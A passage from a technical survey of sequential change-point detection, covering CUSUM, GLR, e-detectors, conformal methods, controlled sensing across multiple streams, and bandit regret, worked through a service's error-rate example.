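| Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos | ARL of a million | 139 points | 662 requests |
| Das and Ganguly | At most a 1% chance in 10,000 requests | about 1,300 points | about 6,500 requests |

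The threshold from Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos's formula is high partly because the formula uses only the range of the scores, so it has to allow for an error rate near one half, where the outcomes vary most. Das and Ganguly's threshold is far higher because their bound does not use the downward drift that keeps CUSUM low when nothing has changed. The bound would hold even if the scores averaged zero. In their experiments, Das and Ganguly chose the threshold by simulating the system without an attack.

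## When the distributions before and after the change are unknown

CUSUM's exact optimality depends on knowing the distributions before and after the change, and an operator rarely knows either. Some newer detectors require much less knowledge of these distributions and still guarantee a minimum ARL, but they detect changes more slowly or need a long stable record before the change.

### Guessing the size of the shift

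A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of δ in a Gaussian mean adds x − δ/2 for each observation x. If the mean rises by some other amount, the sum changes by that amount minus δ/2 per step on average. It therefore climbs after the change only if the actual shift is more than half the design shift. After a smaller shift, the sum still drifts downward, and an alarm occurs only after a chance run of high values.

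The table gives expected delays from Siegmund's approximation. Every detector in it has an ARL of 1,000.

| Actual shift | CUSUM designed for 1σ | CUSUM designed for 0.25σ | CUSUM designed for the actual shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25σ | 147 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.5σ | 39 | 35 | 31 |
| 1σ | 10.5 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| 2σ | 3.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 |

In this example, underestimating the size of the shift delays detection less than overestimating it. The detector designed for a 0.25σ shift takes about five observations longer than necessary to find a 1σ shift, while the detector designed for a 1σ shift takes 64 longer to find a 0.25σ shift.

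A stricter false-alarm requirement widens the second gap. With an ARL of 10,000, the matched detector finds the 0.25σ shift in 153 observations, while the 1σ detector takes 524. The delay grows like log γ if the sum tends to rise after the change, but like a power of γ if it tends to fall, in this case roughly the square root.

In the running example, the points that the 30-point CUSUM adds and subtracts cancel out on average at an error rate of 0.25. It detects a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 in 118 requests but takes about 630 to detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.23.

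### Estimating the shift from the data

One remedy is to estimate the shift from the data. For every possible time of change, a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) detector finds the post-change distribution that best fits the later data and measures the evidence for it. For a change in the mean of a Gaussian with σ = 1, the evidence from the last n observations is S²/(2n), where S is the sum of their deviations from the old mean.

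Choosing the f1 that best fits the data after seeing it inflates the likelihood ratio. For a fixed f1, the ratio averages 1 before the change, which is why a threshold of log γ is high enough for CUSUM. The maximized ratio averages more than 1, and for a single Gaussian observation its average is infinite, so the operator has to find the threshold another way, such as by simulation.

GLR is also slow to compute, because every new observation requires a search over all earlier times. A common shortcut is to search only a recent window. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, that window must be at least as long as the detection delay, so smaller shifts need longer windows.

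A mixture avoids the inflated evidence by choosing several possible shifts and their weights in advance, then taking the weighted average of their likelihood ratios. Each ratio has mean 1 before the change, so the weighted average does too, and the threshold of log γ still works. If the true shift has weight w, the evidence for it must reach log(γ/w) instead of log γ, which adds about log(1/w)/KL to the delay. With equal weights on five shifts, the added delay is about 3 observations for a 1σ shift and 52 for a 0.25σ shift.

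Window-limited CUSUM instead estimates f1 from the w observations before the current one and uses that estimate in the ordinary recursion. Because the estimate is fixed before the new observation arrives, the likelihood ratio still averages 1 given the past. Each step needs only one estimate and one addition.

Detection depends heavily on the window length. When a Gaussian mean is estimated by the sample mean of the last w observations, estimation error reduces the average gain per observation from KL to KL − 1/(2w) once the window holds only new data. For a 1σ shift, a window of 10 reduces the gain from 0.5 to 0.45. For a 0.25σ shift, a window of 16 reduces it from 0.03125 to zero, so the sum doesn't climb on average. A longer window gives a better estimate but takes longer to fill with new data. The paper's solution is to run several windows in parallel.

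The paper proves that window-limited CUSUM is first-order optimal if w tends to infinity more slowly than log γ. It assumes that f0 is known, on the grounds that a large enough historical record makes the error in estimating it negligible.

### How much an estimated baseline matters

The record of pre-change data may have to be very large. Suppose an operator estimates the pre-change mean from n observations, keeps that estimate fixed, and sets the threshold for an average run length (ARL) of 1,000. The table shows the actual ARL when the estimate is one standard error too low or too high.

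| Observations in the baseline | CUSUM for 1σ: too low / too high | CUSUM for 0.25σ: too low / too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | about 210 / 6,200 | about 110 / 52,000 |
| 100 | about 440 / 2,400 | about 260 / 6,100 |
| 10,000 | about 920 / 1,090 | about 860 / 1,180 |

Error in the estimated baseline mean affects a detector for small shifts more because its slack is small. With 25 baseline observations, one standard error is 0.2σ, which is more than the slack of 0.125σ, so the sum can climb when nothing has changed.

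Averaging over possible baselines hides how many detectors have a low ARL. For the 1σ detector with 100 baseline observations, the average ARL is about 1,500, well above the target, but half of such detectors have an ARL below 1,000. A company that runs only one of them does not benefit from the high average.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated clinical risk models for 16 diseases, each with three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. A CUSUM monitored the gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance, with one observation per window of 1,200 patients. The detector estimated the normal gap from eight windows and set its threshold mainly at a fixed multiple of the gap's standard deviation across those windows. The team widened the gap at window 20.

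With the multiple fixed at six, the detector found 40 of the 48 shifts and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from 5 of the 16 runs with one seed. Another seed accounted for 7 of the 8 misses. It had the noisiest baseline, so its average threshold under the rule was the highest. Raising the multiple from four to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but seven shifts with that seed went undetected at every setting.

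Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not transfer to another, but their settings suggest an additional explanation. The gap's standard deviation was around 0.05, so a mean of eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the slack of 0.005. If the windows are independent and roughly normal, the sum drifts upward without any change in about 39% of runs. Because the data are synthetic and there were only three seeds, the study does not establish how often such clusters would occur in real hospitals.

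### A range of acceptable baselines

An operator may not need to know the normal error rate exactly. Drinking-water rules, for example, set a maximum level for a contaminant, and any level below it is acceptable. Mei (2006) gives this example in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* and replaces the single f0 with a range.

Suppose any error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 is acceptable and the rate after a fault is known to be 0.3. If the operator wants to maximize the smallest ARL over the acceptable range, the exact solution is the CUSUM for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Mei sets a stronger goal of the longest possible ARL at every acceptable rate for a given delay. His detector raises an alarm only when it has enough evidence against every acceptable rate, and it requires more evidence against rates further from 0.3. It achieves this goal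 in the limit, but its delay includes an extra term on the order of the square root of the delay.

The delay from that extra term isn't worth accepting in the running example. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 at a rate of 0.2, Mei's formula adds about 30 requests to a delay of 245, while the ARL at a rate of 0.1 rises from on the order of 10^11 requests to more than 10^16. At 10,000 requests a day, even the lower ARL is tens of thousands of years.

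Ram and Ramdas treat any class of baselines, with or without a formula for its members. If a detector has an ARL of at least γ for every f0 in the class, then in the limit its delay cannot be shorter than

log γ / (KL divergence from f1 to the nearest permitted f0).

The proof takes the block argument for a single known pre-change distribution f0 and applies it to the possible f0 nearest the post-change distribution. This works because the detector has to meet the ARL requirement under that f0 too.

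A generous limit can therefore slow detection. If the true rate is 0.15 and rises to 0.3, the KL divergence that determines the delay is 0.072 when f0 is known, but only 0.028 when the monitor must allow for any pre-change rate up to 0.2. With γ = 1,000, this increases the first-order delay from 96 requests to 245. No other design can remove this difference asymptotically, because it comes from the requirement to limit false alarms even at a rate of 0.2.

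### Betting against the old error rate

For data with known bounds and an upper limit on the mean, Ram and Ramdas attain their lower bound with an e-detector that works like a series of bets.

If a failure rate of up to 0.2 is acceptable, a bet on failure that returns five times the stake is fair at a rate of 0.2 and loses money on average at any lower rate. A gambler who bets one eighth of the current money on each request keeps seven eighths after a success and has 7/8 + 5/8 = 1.5 times as much after a failure. These factors, 0.875 and 1.5, are the likelihood ratios for a rise in the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.3.

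Since the time of the change is unknown, the gambler starts a new one-dollar bet before every request and keeps all the earlier ones running. The total R then follows the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, which multiplies 1 + R by 1.5 or 0.875 after each request. The ten requests used earlier to illustrate CUSUM give these totals:

| Request | Outcome | Dollars put in | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | success | 1 | 0.88 |
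| 2 | failure | 2 | 2.81 |
| 3 | success | 3 | 3.34 |
| 4 | success | 4 | 3.79 |
| 5 | success | 5 | 4.19 |
| 6 | success | 6 | 4.55 |
| 7 | failure | 7 | 8.32 |
| 8 | failure | 8 | 13.98 |
| 9 | success | 9 | 13.10 |
| 10 | failure | 10 | 21.16 |

The dollar added before request 7 has grown the most, to 2.95. The logarithm of 2.95 is 1.083, which is CUSUM's sum at that point.

If the failure rate never exceeds 0.2, no betting strategy can make a profit on average. Whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop, the expected total is at most the expected number of dollars put in. This inequality is the defining property of an e-detector. The monitor raises an alarm when the total, R, reaches γ. Because the gambler puts in one dollar per request, the earlier argument for a known f0 still gives an ARL of at least γ, now for every failure rate up to 0.2.

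The guarantee need not be very conservative. A single failure multiplies the money by at most 1.5, so with γ = 1,000 and a true rate of exactly 0.2, the ARL is between 1,000 and about 1,500.

A stake of one eighth suits a rise to 0.3 but loses money if the rise is only to 0.23, just as the CUSUM designed for 0.3 tends to fall in that case. Ram and Ramdas therefore split each dollar among many stakes. This keeps the guarantee because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Ramdas shows that averaging does not work this way for a weaker kind of process, one that can represent every rule with an ARL of at least γ.

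With five equally weighted stakes, one of which is one eighth, the upper bound on the delay after a rise to 0.3 increases from 260 to 317 requests. To attain the lower bound for every possible f1, Ram and Ramdas use infinitely many stakes and put a positive share of the money on each. For any one f1, the delay added by dividing the money stays fixed as log γ grows, so it does not affect the first-order delay.

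The method also works for error scores x anywhere between 0 and 1. If the acceptable mean is at most m, a stake of λ multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x/m − 1). Suppose that every request had an error score of 0.2 before the change and has 0.3 after it. Someone who knew both scores would notice the change at once. The e-detector takes longer because it must allow for a stream that scores 0.3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which also has a mean of 0.2. With m = 0.2 and γ = 1,000, its first-order delay is 17 requests.

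### When there is no limit on the mean

The service may not know any upper limit on its normal error rate, only that the rate should stay constant. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, let f0 and f1 be any two members of the same class. Their method runs an e-detector against every candidate constant distribution and raises an alarm only when it has rejected all of them. The true distribution is one of the candidates, so the ARL guarantee remains exact.

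The lower bound of Ram and Ramdas gives no useful limit here because the distribution after the change is itself an acceptable baseline, so its distance to the nearest baseline is zero. If the rate is 0.3 from the first request, that stream is indistinguishable from a normal one with a rate of 0.3. A measure that uses the worst-case time of change is therefore useless.

The monitor needs enough data from before the change to rule out a constant rate of 0.3. Each request at the old rate of 0.2 adds 0.0257 on average to the log evidence against that constant rate, so reaching log 1,000 takes about 270 such requests, however many requests follow the change. Saha and Ramdas therefore prove their delay bounds for changes that come late. The bounds require the time before the change to grow faster than log γ but more slowly than any power of γ as γ grows.

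### Which changes any detector can find

Ramdas asks when a detector can exist, given a class of distributions before the change and another class after it. Besides the ARL requirement, he caps the chance of a false alarm by step n at n/γ, since the ARL requirement alone permits the artificial rule with the stuck bit. A class of changes counts as detectable if, for each f1 in it, the worst-case delay becomes negligible compared with γ as γ grows.

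The changes are detectable exactly when there is a countable set of tests with fixed sample sizes that includes, for each f1, at least one test that is more likely to reject under f1 than under any permitted f0.

One direction of the proof constructs bets from tests. A test that rejects more often under f1 than under every f0 provides a bet that can grow under f1 and is never profitable before the change. An e-detector can divide its money among a countable list of bets, giving each a positive share. After the change, at least one of them grows exponentially, so the delay is at most of the order of log γ.

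Conversely, a detector can be used as a test. The test runs the detector for γ − 1 observations and, if it raises an alarm at time T, rejects the hypothesis of no change with probability (γ − T)/γ. When nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm within the first n observations is at most n/γ, which keeps the probability of rejection below one half. If the expected delay is below γ/2, the probability of rejection after a change is above one half.

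By the theorem, either a single e-detector detects every change in the class with a delay of order log γ, or every family of detectors that meets the two false-alarm conditions has some change for which its worst-case delay is at least γ/2 for every integer γ ≥ 3. A delay of γ/2 is little better than a timer would achieve without using the data.

The running example easily meets this condition. If the error rate is at most 0.2 before the change and above 0.2 after it, a single request is more likely to fail after the change, so one test is enough. However, no upper limit on the detection delay holds for all such changes, because a rise to 0.2001 takes far longer to detect than a rise to 0.3. Such a limit requires a gap between the two classes of distributions, for example an error rate of at least 0.3 after the change.

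Ramdas also gives a case in which each possible change is detectable by itself but no single detector works for all of them. The observations are numbers between 0 and 1. Before the change, every set of total length zero has probability at most one half. After it, some such set has probability one. If that set is known, a monitor can double its money on every observation after the change by betting that the observation will fall in the set. But there are uncountably many possible sets, and no countable list of tests covers them all. This is unlikely to matter for a service that records successes and failures.

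### Detectors that use only ranks

Conformal detectors need no model of f0 or f1. They compare each new observation, or a numerical score computed from it, with all the earlier ones and record its rank, with ties broken at random, as a number between 0 and 1 called the conformal p-value. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform, whatever f0 is. After a change, the p-values tend to bunch together, and a monitor can detect the change by betting that they will.

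Suppose the service has a long record with 20% failures. A new failure then gets a p-value in the top fifth of the range, and a success gets one below it. If the failure rate rises to 30%, then 30% of the p-values fall in the top fifth. The best bet multiplies the money by 1.5 for a p-value in the top fifth and by 0.875 otherwise. These are the same factors as before, but the monitor did not need to be given the normal failure rate of 20%.

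The new failures are also added to the record. If 1,000 requests at a failure rate of 0.2 are followed by 1,000 at 0.3, a quarter of the requests in the record are failures, and the same bet is no longer the right one. A conformal detector's baseline gradually moves toward the new rate, as the running average does in the Page-Hinkley test.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that earlier conformal detectors can be very slow even with a long record. Those built to limit the total probability of a false alarm can have a delay proportional to the time before the change, and those built for an ARL of γ can have a delay of order √γ. These delays arise because the bets have been running since the beginning. In a mixture, nearly all the money can move to bets that do well while nothing changes, leaving little on those that would profit from a change.

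Their remedy is to restart the whole mixture at every step. In a simulation where a Gaussian mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations and the total false-alarm probability was limited to 5%, the restarted detector was up to about 350 times faster than the older one. With scores learned from the data, the delay under an ARL requirement approaches log γ / KL, where KL is the divergence between the true f1 and f0, even though neither distribution is known in advance. Like the results of Saha and Ramdas, this holds only for late changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can be optimal in this sense if the time of the change stays fixed.

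A method that is valid for every distribution can still miss some changes completely, depending on the score it uses. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves that if a score has the same distribution before and after a change, a test based on that score is no more likely to detect the change than to raise a false alarm. For example, if failures become more common for one group of users and equally less common for another group of the same size, a monitor of the overall failure rate is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

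### What the guarantees still assume

The false-alarm guarantees in the table hold for every γ, while the optimality results for delay hold only in a limit.

| Detector | Needed for an ARL of at least γ | Needed for the best first-order delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window-limited CUSUM | f0 known, independent data | f1 of a known form, a suitable window, γ → ∞ |
| E-detector for a bounded mean | Known bounds, mean given the past at most m before the change | Independent data, mean above m after the change, γ → ∞ |
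| E-detector of Saha and Ramdas | A known class that contains f0, independent data in the main version | Conditions on the class, a late change, γ → ∞ |
| Conformal e-detector | Exchangeable data before the change | Independent data, learned scores, a late change, γ → ∞ |

The second row makes the weakest assumption about dependence, requiring only that the chance of a failure never exceed m, whatever has happened so far. Clustered failures can still violate it. With the correlation of 0.1 considered earlier, the overall failure rate is 0.2, but the chance of a failure rises to 28% right after another failure. The bet on the next request then gains 5% on average even though nothing has changed, so the ARL guarantee no longer holds. Saha and Ramdas construct a separate e-detector for a two-state Markov chain, which could handle such clusters.

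Daily cycles cause a different problem because they make the data non-exchangeable. Suppose the error rate is 0.15 at night and 0.25 during the day, with 5,000 requests in each half. Against a long record with an average rate of 0.2, a conformal detector with a well-chosen bet would gain about 37 units of log-evidence every day, far above the alarm threshold of log 1,000, or about 6.9. It would therefore raise an alarm every day for a real but routine change. An e-detector with m = 0.25 would tolerate the cycle, but if the daytime rate then rose to 0.3, the first-order delay with γ = 1,000 would be about 1,080 requests instead of 245.

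## Detecting a change when only the chosen option is observed

The detectors described so far receive every observation in their stream, but the service with five options observes only the option in use. Its monitor therefore has to choose which option to observe as well as when to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this quickest detection with controlled sensing. In the pure form of the problem, the monitor observes one stream at each step, and the only goals are a short delay and few false alarms. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) borrows its sampling policy from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner seeks reward, but stresses that the two problems differ fundamentally because performance is measured differently in each.

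CUSUM's exact theorem compares alarm rules that all receive the same data. When only the chosen option is observed, the monitor's choices determine which data exist. If the service tries an idle option on every fiftieth request, the theorem still shows that no alarm rule beats CUSUM on those outcomes, but not whether every fiftieth request is a good schedule. If the service never tries an option, an alarm rule receives no data about it and can do no better than raising an alarm at a preset time.

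### An option that improves unnoticed

Suppose an idle option fails on 30% of requests until its provider repairs it, and on 10% afterwards. Successes are now the evidence for a change. A CUSUM that adds one point for a success and subtracts four for a failure fits this change closely, and would fit a fall to about 12% exactly. The table shows its detection delay when the service tries the option on different shares of its requests, with thresholds that keep the ARL between 56,000 and 59,000 requests in every case.

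| Share of requests sent to the option | Threshold | Observations until the alarm | Requests until the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 37 points | 70 | 70 |
| 20% | 30 points | 56 | 280 |
| 2% | 20 points | 36 | 1,800 |
| 0.2% | 11 points | 18 | 9,100 |
| 0% | none | none | no limit |

Fewer observations mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so a lower threshold is enough, but this recovers only a small part of the loss. At 10,000 requests a day, the service would detect the repair within about ten minutes if it observed every outcome, but only after more than four hours if it tried the option on 2% of requests.

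### The limit for any way of searching

A monitor that can choose where to look should do better than a fixed 2%. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, prove how much better. As γ tends to infinity, no combination of a sampling rule and an alarm rule can have a Lorden delay shorter than

log γ / (largest KL divergence among the available options).

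This is the delay of a CUSUM that from the start watches the option with the largest KL divergence. Whichever option the monitor picks, each observation provides on average at most that much evidence of a change, so the usual limit on early detection still applies.

The guarantee against false alarms also still holds. Before the change, the likelihood ratio of the next outcome averages 1 whichever option the monitor chooses, as long as it bases the choice on past data. The martingale argument for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic therefore still applies, and a threshold of log γ gives an ARL of at least γ under every such sampling rule.

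If only one option changes, a monitor that observes all the options at once has no advantage in the first-order limit over one that observes a single option at a time, because the unchanged options provide no evidence of a change. If all four idle options improved together, observing them all would provide four times as much evidence per request, and a monitor that observes one at a time could not detect the change as quickly.

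### Staying until the evidence runs out

Dragalin proposed a simple scanning rule in 1996, according to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). The monitor runs a CUSUM on one option and keeps observing that option while the sum is positive. When the sum falls to zero or below, the monitor resets it and moves to the next option.

Suppose the service could send each request to one of its four idle options. All four have an error rate of 0.3 until one improves to 0.1. Before the change, the sum behaves exactly like that of a CUSUM on a single option, because all four have the same error rate. A threshold of 37 points therefore still gives an ARL of about 57,700 requests.

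After the change, the monitor still needs an average of 70 requests on the improved option, and it spends the rest of the delay searching. A visit to an unchanged option lasts 4.9 requests on average. Each visit to the improved option has an even chance of leading to the alarm. Otherwise the monitor cycles through the other options again, so it visits the improved option twice on average. If it had just left the improved option when the change came, it passes through three unchanged options before each visit, and the search takes an average of 2 × 3 × 4.9, or about 29, requests.

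The table compares this rule with two others at about the same ARL. The last column is for the case where one of 100 idle options improves.

| Monitor | Delay with 4 options | Delay with 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees every option at each step and runs a CUSUM on each | about 82 | about 110 |
| Sees one option and stays until its sum resets | about 99 | about 1,040 |
| Sees one option and rotates after every request | about 280 | about 7,000 |

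With four options, observing all of them saves only about 17 requests, because most of the searching monitor's visits to unchanged options are short.

The search is also why a rule can be optimal to first order and still slow. A tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 20 requests to the time on the improved option and none to the search, so the search becomes a negligible share of the delay as the ARL tends to infinity. With 100 options, however, the search takes about 970 of the 1,040 requests, and its share would fall to 10% only at an ARL of more than 10^400 requests.

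Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, prove a bound whose search term likewise grows with the number of streams but not with γ. The streams may depend on one another at any given moment. The rule can also sample streams in pairs, which is necessary if the change affects only the correlation between them. The paper assumes that f0 is known and that each stream, or group of streams, has a finite list of possible distributions after the change. The rule is first-order optimal if that list has a single entry and either one stream changes or all the changed streams have the same KL divergence. For one changed stream, Xu, Mei and Moustakides had already proved in 2021 that the gap to a monitor that observes every stream stays bounded.

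When the changes differ in size, the monitor can settle on the option that improved less. Suppose one idle option improves from 0.3 to 0.1 and another from 0.3 to only 0.25, and the monitor has the right scores for both. The KL divergences are 0.116 and 0.0062, so the bound allows a delay 19 times the best possible. The monitor may keep observing the slightly improved option, because its sum also tends to rise, and never observe the other.

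Chaudhuri and colleagues also use a milder measure of detection delay than Lorden's. It takes the worst case over past data from the changed streams but averages over past data from the rest. If the sum for an unchanged option is at 25 points when another option improves, the sum takes around 50 requests to run down before the search can resume. The sum can be anywhere up to the threshold, so this delay can grow in proportion to log γ, and the rule is not first-order optimal by Lorden's original measure.

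### Treating evidence as a reward

When a change affects some options more than others, the detector can learn which option gives the most evidence. Veeravalli and colleagues use a window of recent observations to estimate which of a finite list of changes has occurred. They then observe the option with the largest KL divergence for that change, except at a few scheduled times when they choose at random. The procedure is first-order optimal by Lorden's measure for every change on the list. But if any nonempty subset of the options may change, the list for ten options has 1,023 entries.

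Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, avoid the list by adapting the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for bandits, which prefers options that either have done well or have had few tries. Their reward is the evidence itself, the log-likelihood ratio of each outcome. They divide time into blocks of L steps and compute for each option

average evidence in this block + √(4v · log L / n),

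where n is the number of looks at the option in the block and v bounds how widely the evidence varies. The monitor looks at the option with the highest value, adds the outcome's evidence to a single CUSUM shared by all options, and raises an alarm at log γ. At the end of the block, it forgets the averages but keeps the CUSUM. Without these restarts, the averages would mostly describe the time before the change, and the monitor would rarely look anywhere except at the option that seemed best then.

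Huang and colleagues assume that f0 and f1 are known for each option and allow any subset of the options to change. Their procedure attains the lower bound of Veeravalli and colleagues, by Lorden's measure, if L tends to infinity more slowly than log γ. A high sum on the wrong option does no harm here, because the sum does not affect which option the monitor observes.

Their proof also gives an explicit bound. For a change at the start, the expected delay with threshold h is at most

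L · (h + c(1 + √h)) / (L · KL − R).

Here KL is the largest divergence among the changed options, c is a constant, and R is an upper bound on the expected evidence a block loses by observing worse options. R is the sum of 3Δ + 16 · log L/Δ over those options, where Δ is the gap between an option's average evidence and the best option's. Because R grows only like log L, it is negligible relative to L in long blocks.

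In the example with four idle options, one of which improves to 0.1, the denominator is positive only if blocks are longer than about 14,700 requests. The theorem also requires log γ to be much larger than the block length, but log γ is only 11 for an ARL of 60,000. The bound therefore gives no information at any realistic ARL.

The procedure may not need blocks that long. A rough calculation suggests that, in the same example, the shared sum rises after the change only if blocks are longer than about 160 requests. In shorter blocks, the monitor spends so much time on the three unchanged options that their negative evidence outweighs the positive evidence from the fourth. A version with a separate CUSUM for each option, which Huang and colleagues also prove first-order optimal, avoids this problem.

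Huang and colleagues' simulations used ten streams and much shorter blocks, of eight times the logarithm of the threshold (20 steps at a threshold of 11). In the Gaussian case, the mean rose by 0.1 standard deviations in two streams and by one standard deviation in a third. At equal ARLs, the shared version had the shortest delays, closely followed by the version with separate sums and then by the windowed procedure of Veeravalli and colleagues. Staying with a stream until its sum reset was much slower, even slower than plain rotation. Settling on a stream with one of the small shifts lengthens the delay, because each observation there provides little evidence.

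When the distributions are unknown, Huang and colleagues replace each option's log-likelihood ratio with a GLR statistic, which here estimates f0 as well as f1. In simulations, this version detected changes much sooner than rotation with the same statistic, but they have not proved anything about its delay or ARL.

### Switching at random, less and less often

A monitor can also explore at random. *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (2025) keeps a minimum sampling probability for every line. Veeravalli and colleagues estimate that if a constant share ε of all observations is random, the detection delay is generally about 1/(1 − ε) times that of a monitor already set to look in the right place, however large γ is. Exploring on 10% of steps therefore lengthens the delay by about 11% in the limit of large γ.

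Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, remove this factor by exploring less as time passes. Their monitor keeps a GLR statistic for each of M streams. With probability

min(1, M / t^(1/3)),

where t is the time since the currently estimated change point, it looks at a random stream. Otherwise it looks at the stream with the largest statistic. It raises an alarm when any statistic reaches the threshold.

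The method assumes that all streams share a known f0 and that the mean of one stream shifts by an unknown amount. It needs neither a minimum size for the shift nor a list of possible shifts. Kartzman and colleagues prove that the ARL with M streams is at least 1/M of the ARL with one stream at the same threshold, and in their simulations it hardly depended on M. They bound the delay for a change at the start. Exploration adds an amount that grows like the delay to the power 2/3, so its share vanishes as the delay grows. They call the result "approximately" optimal because it covers only a change at the start and because one step replaces the GLR's estimate of the change point with CUSUM's.

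In their simulations, the share vanishes slowly as the threshold rises. With ten Gaussian streams, one of which shifts by one standard deviation, and a threshold of 1,000, the delay was about 6,000 steps, three times the first-order bound of 2,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the ratio of delay to bound was still 1.68. For ten binary streams, one of which rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the corresponding ratios were 1.85 and 1.32. The ratios hardly changed when the shift came at step 100,000 instead of at the start, which suggests that the theorem's restriction matters little here.

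These thresholds are very high. The threshold is roughly the natural logarithm of the ARL, so a threshold of 1,000 means an ARL of about 10^434 steps.

The exploration schedule accounts for almost all of the excess delay. With ten streams, every look is random for the first 1,000 steps, and more than a tenth of looks are random for the first million. If all the non-random looks go to the right stream, the monitor needs about 6,010 steps to collect 2,000 observations from it, almost exactly the simulated delay. By the same calculation, the threshold would have to reach about 1.5 million for the delay to come within 10% of the bound.

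At an ARL of about 3,000, the threshold is 8, and the service usually detects a change of this size while all looks are still random. In that case, the delay grows in proportion to the number of streams, as Kartzman and colleagues found. With four idle options, the schedule has fewer random looks, only the first 64, but the service would still need about 200 requests to collect 70 observations from the improved option. That is about twice the 99 requests it needs if it stays with each option until the sum resets, though this simpler rule requires knowing f1.

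Halme and Koivunen describe two other ways to keep a monitor from getting stuck. One adds a small constant at each step to the statistic of every unobserved stream, so that each is eventually observed. In simulations, this works better than adding nothing, but it is hard to analyze and there is no simple way to choose the constant. The other, Thompson sampling, picks a stream at random according to how likely it is to have changed. Kartzman and colleagues note that the version in *Bandit Change-Point Detection* has no proven bound on its delay.

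### Locating several changes

A service's operator may also want to know where an option's behavior changes, for example at what request length it starts to fail more often. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (Graf and Thuot, 2026) studies this problem for an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is constant except for jumps at several points. The learner repeatedly chooses a point and sees the function's value there with noise, until it can locate N of the jumps to within η with probability at least 1 − δ. The function doesn't change over time, so the result concerns the number of observations, not a detection delay.

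Earlier work by Lazzaro and Pike-Burke had found that, as δ tends to zero, the number needed depends only on the sizes of the N largest jumps. Graf and Thuot show that this leaves out the cost of finding them. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs on average

max 1/(s · Δ²) + (sum of 1/Δ² over the N largest jumps) · log(1/(δη))

observations, where Δ is now the size of a jump and s is its distance from the nearest other jump. The maximum is over all the jumps. They prove matching lower bounds for a class of such problems.

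Suppose an option's error rate is 10 percentage points higher for a narrow band of request lengths that covers 1% of the range. The band has a jump at each edge. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the term for finding the band is 10,000 and the term for locating its edges is about 2,000, in the same units. A learner that tries lengths at random hits the band only once in a hundred tries. The term for finding the band does not depend on δ, so it disappears from the limit as δ tends to zero, just as the contribution from searching does when γ tends to infinity. In Graf and Thuot's simulation with two jumps, the number of observations fell roughly in proportion to 1/s as the jumps moved apart.

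*FAST* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes whose location and time are both unknown. At each step, the monitor observes a new noisy function at only m places. At some unknown time, the average function shifts in a few localized parts. The monitor estimates the shift from recent data and uses upper confidence bounds to choose the m places that should give the most evidence. The paper proves that the shortest possible delay, to first order, is log γ divided by the largest KL divergence that any m places can provide. The method achieves this delay if the monitor finds the best set of places exactly at every step. With 50 candidate places and m = 5, that means comparing more than two million sets. Choosing the places one at a time takes at most 250 evaluations, but the guarantee on the delay then includes an extra constant factor.

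## Change detectors inside algorithms that seek reward

When a service tries an idle option to find out whether it has improved, it sends some requests to an option that is probably worse, and more of them fail. Looking in the wrong place therefore loses reward, whereas in the pure sensing problem it only wasted time. Detection delay alone doesn't capture this loss, so performance is usually measured by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the option that is best at the time.

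Regret counts only the failures that a better choice of option would have avoided. If the error rate of the option in use rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other four options are also at 0.3, the regret is zero because no better option was available. If an idle option improves from 0.3 to 0.1 while the service stays with one at 0.2, every request adds 0.1 to the regret, although the service's error rate has not changed.

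Most of the theory concerns the *piecewise-stationary bandit*. At each of n steps (n is the *horizon*), a learner chooses one of K options and sees only that option's reward. The rewards are independent, and their distributions stay constant except at C unknown change points, where at least one option's distribution changes. If C grows in proportion to n, the regret of any learner that needs even one step to react does too. The theory therefore concentrates on changes that become rarer as the horizon grows.

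### The price of looking

*Forced exploration* means trying options at a set rate regardless of their estimated value. Suppose the service tries each of its four idle options on 2% of requests. Each try fails with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, so exploration adds 4 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.008 failures per request, or 80 a day at 10,000 requests a day.

In return, the service detects an improvement from 0.3 to 0.1 after about 1,800 requests, as calculated earlier, and loses about 180 successes before then. Without exploration, it would lose 1,000 successes a day for as long as the improvement lasted.

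The best rate depends on how often options improve. Let a be the share of requests that each idle option gets, and suppose that an alarm always takes 36 observations of the improved option. If one improvement occurs every n requests, the regret per improvement is about

0.4 · a · n + 3.6/a.

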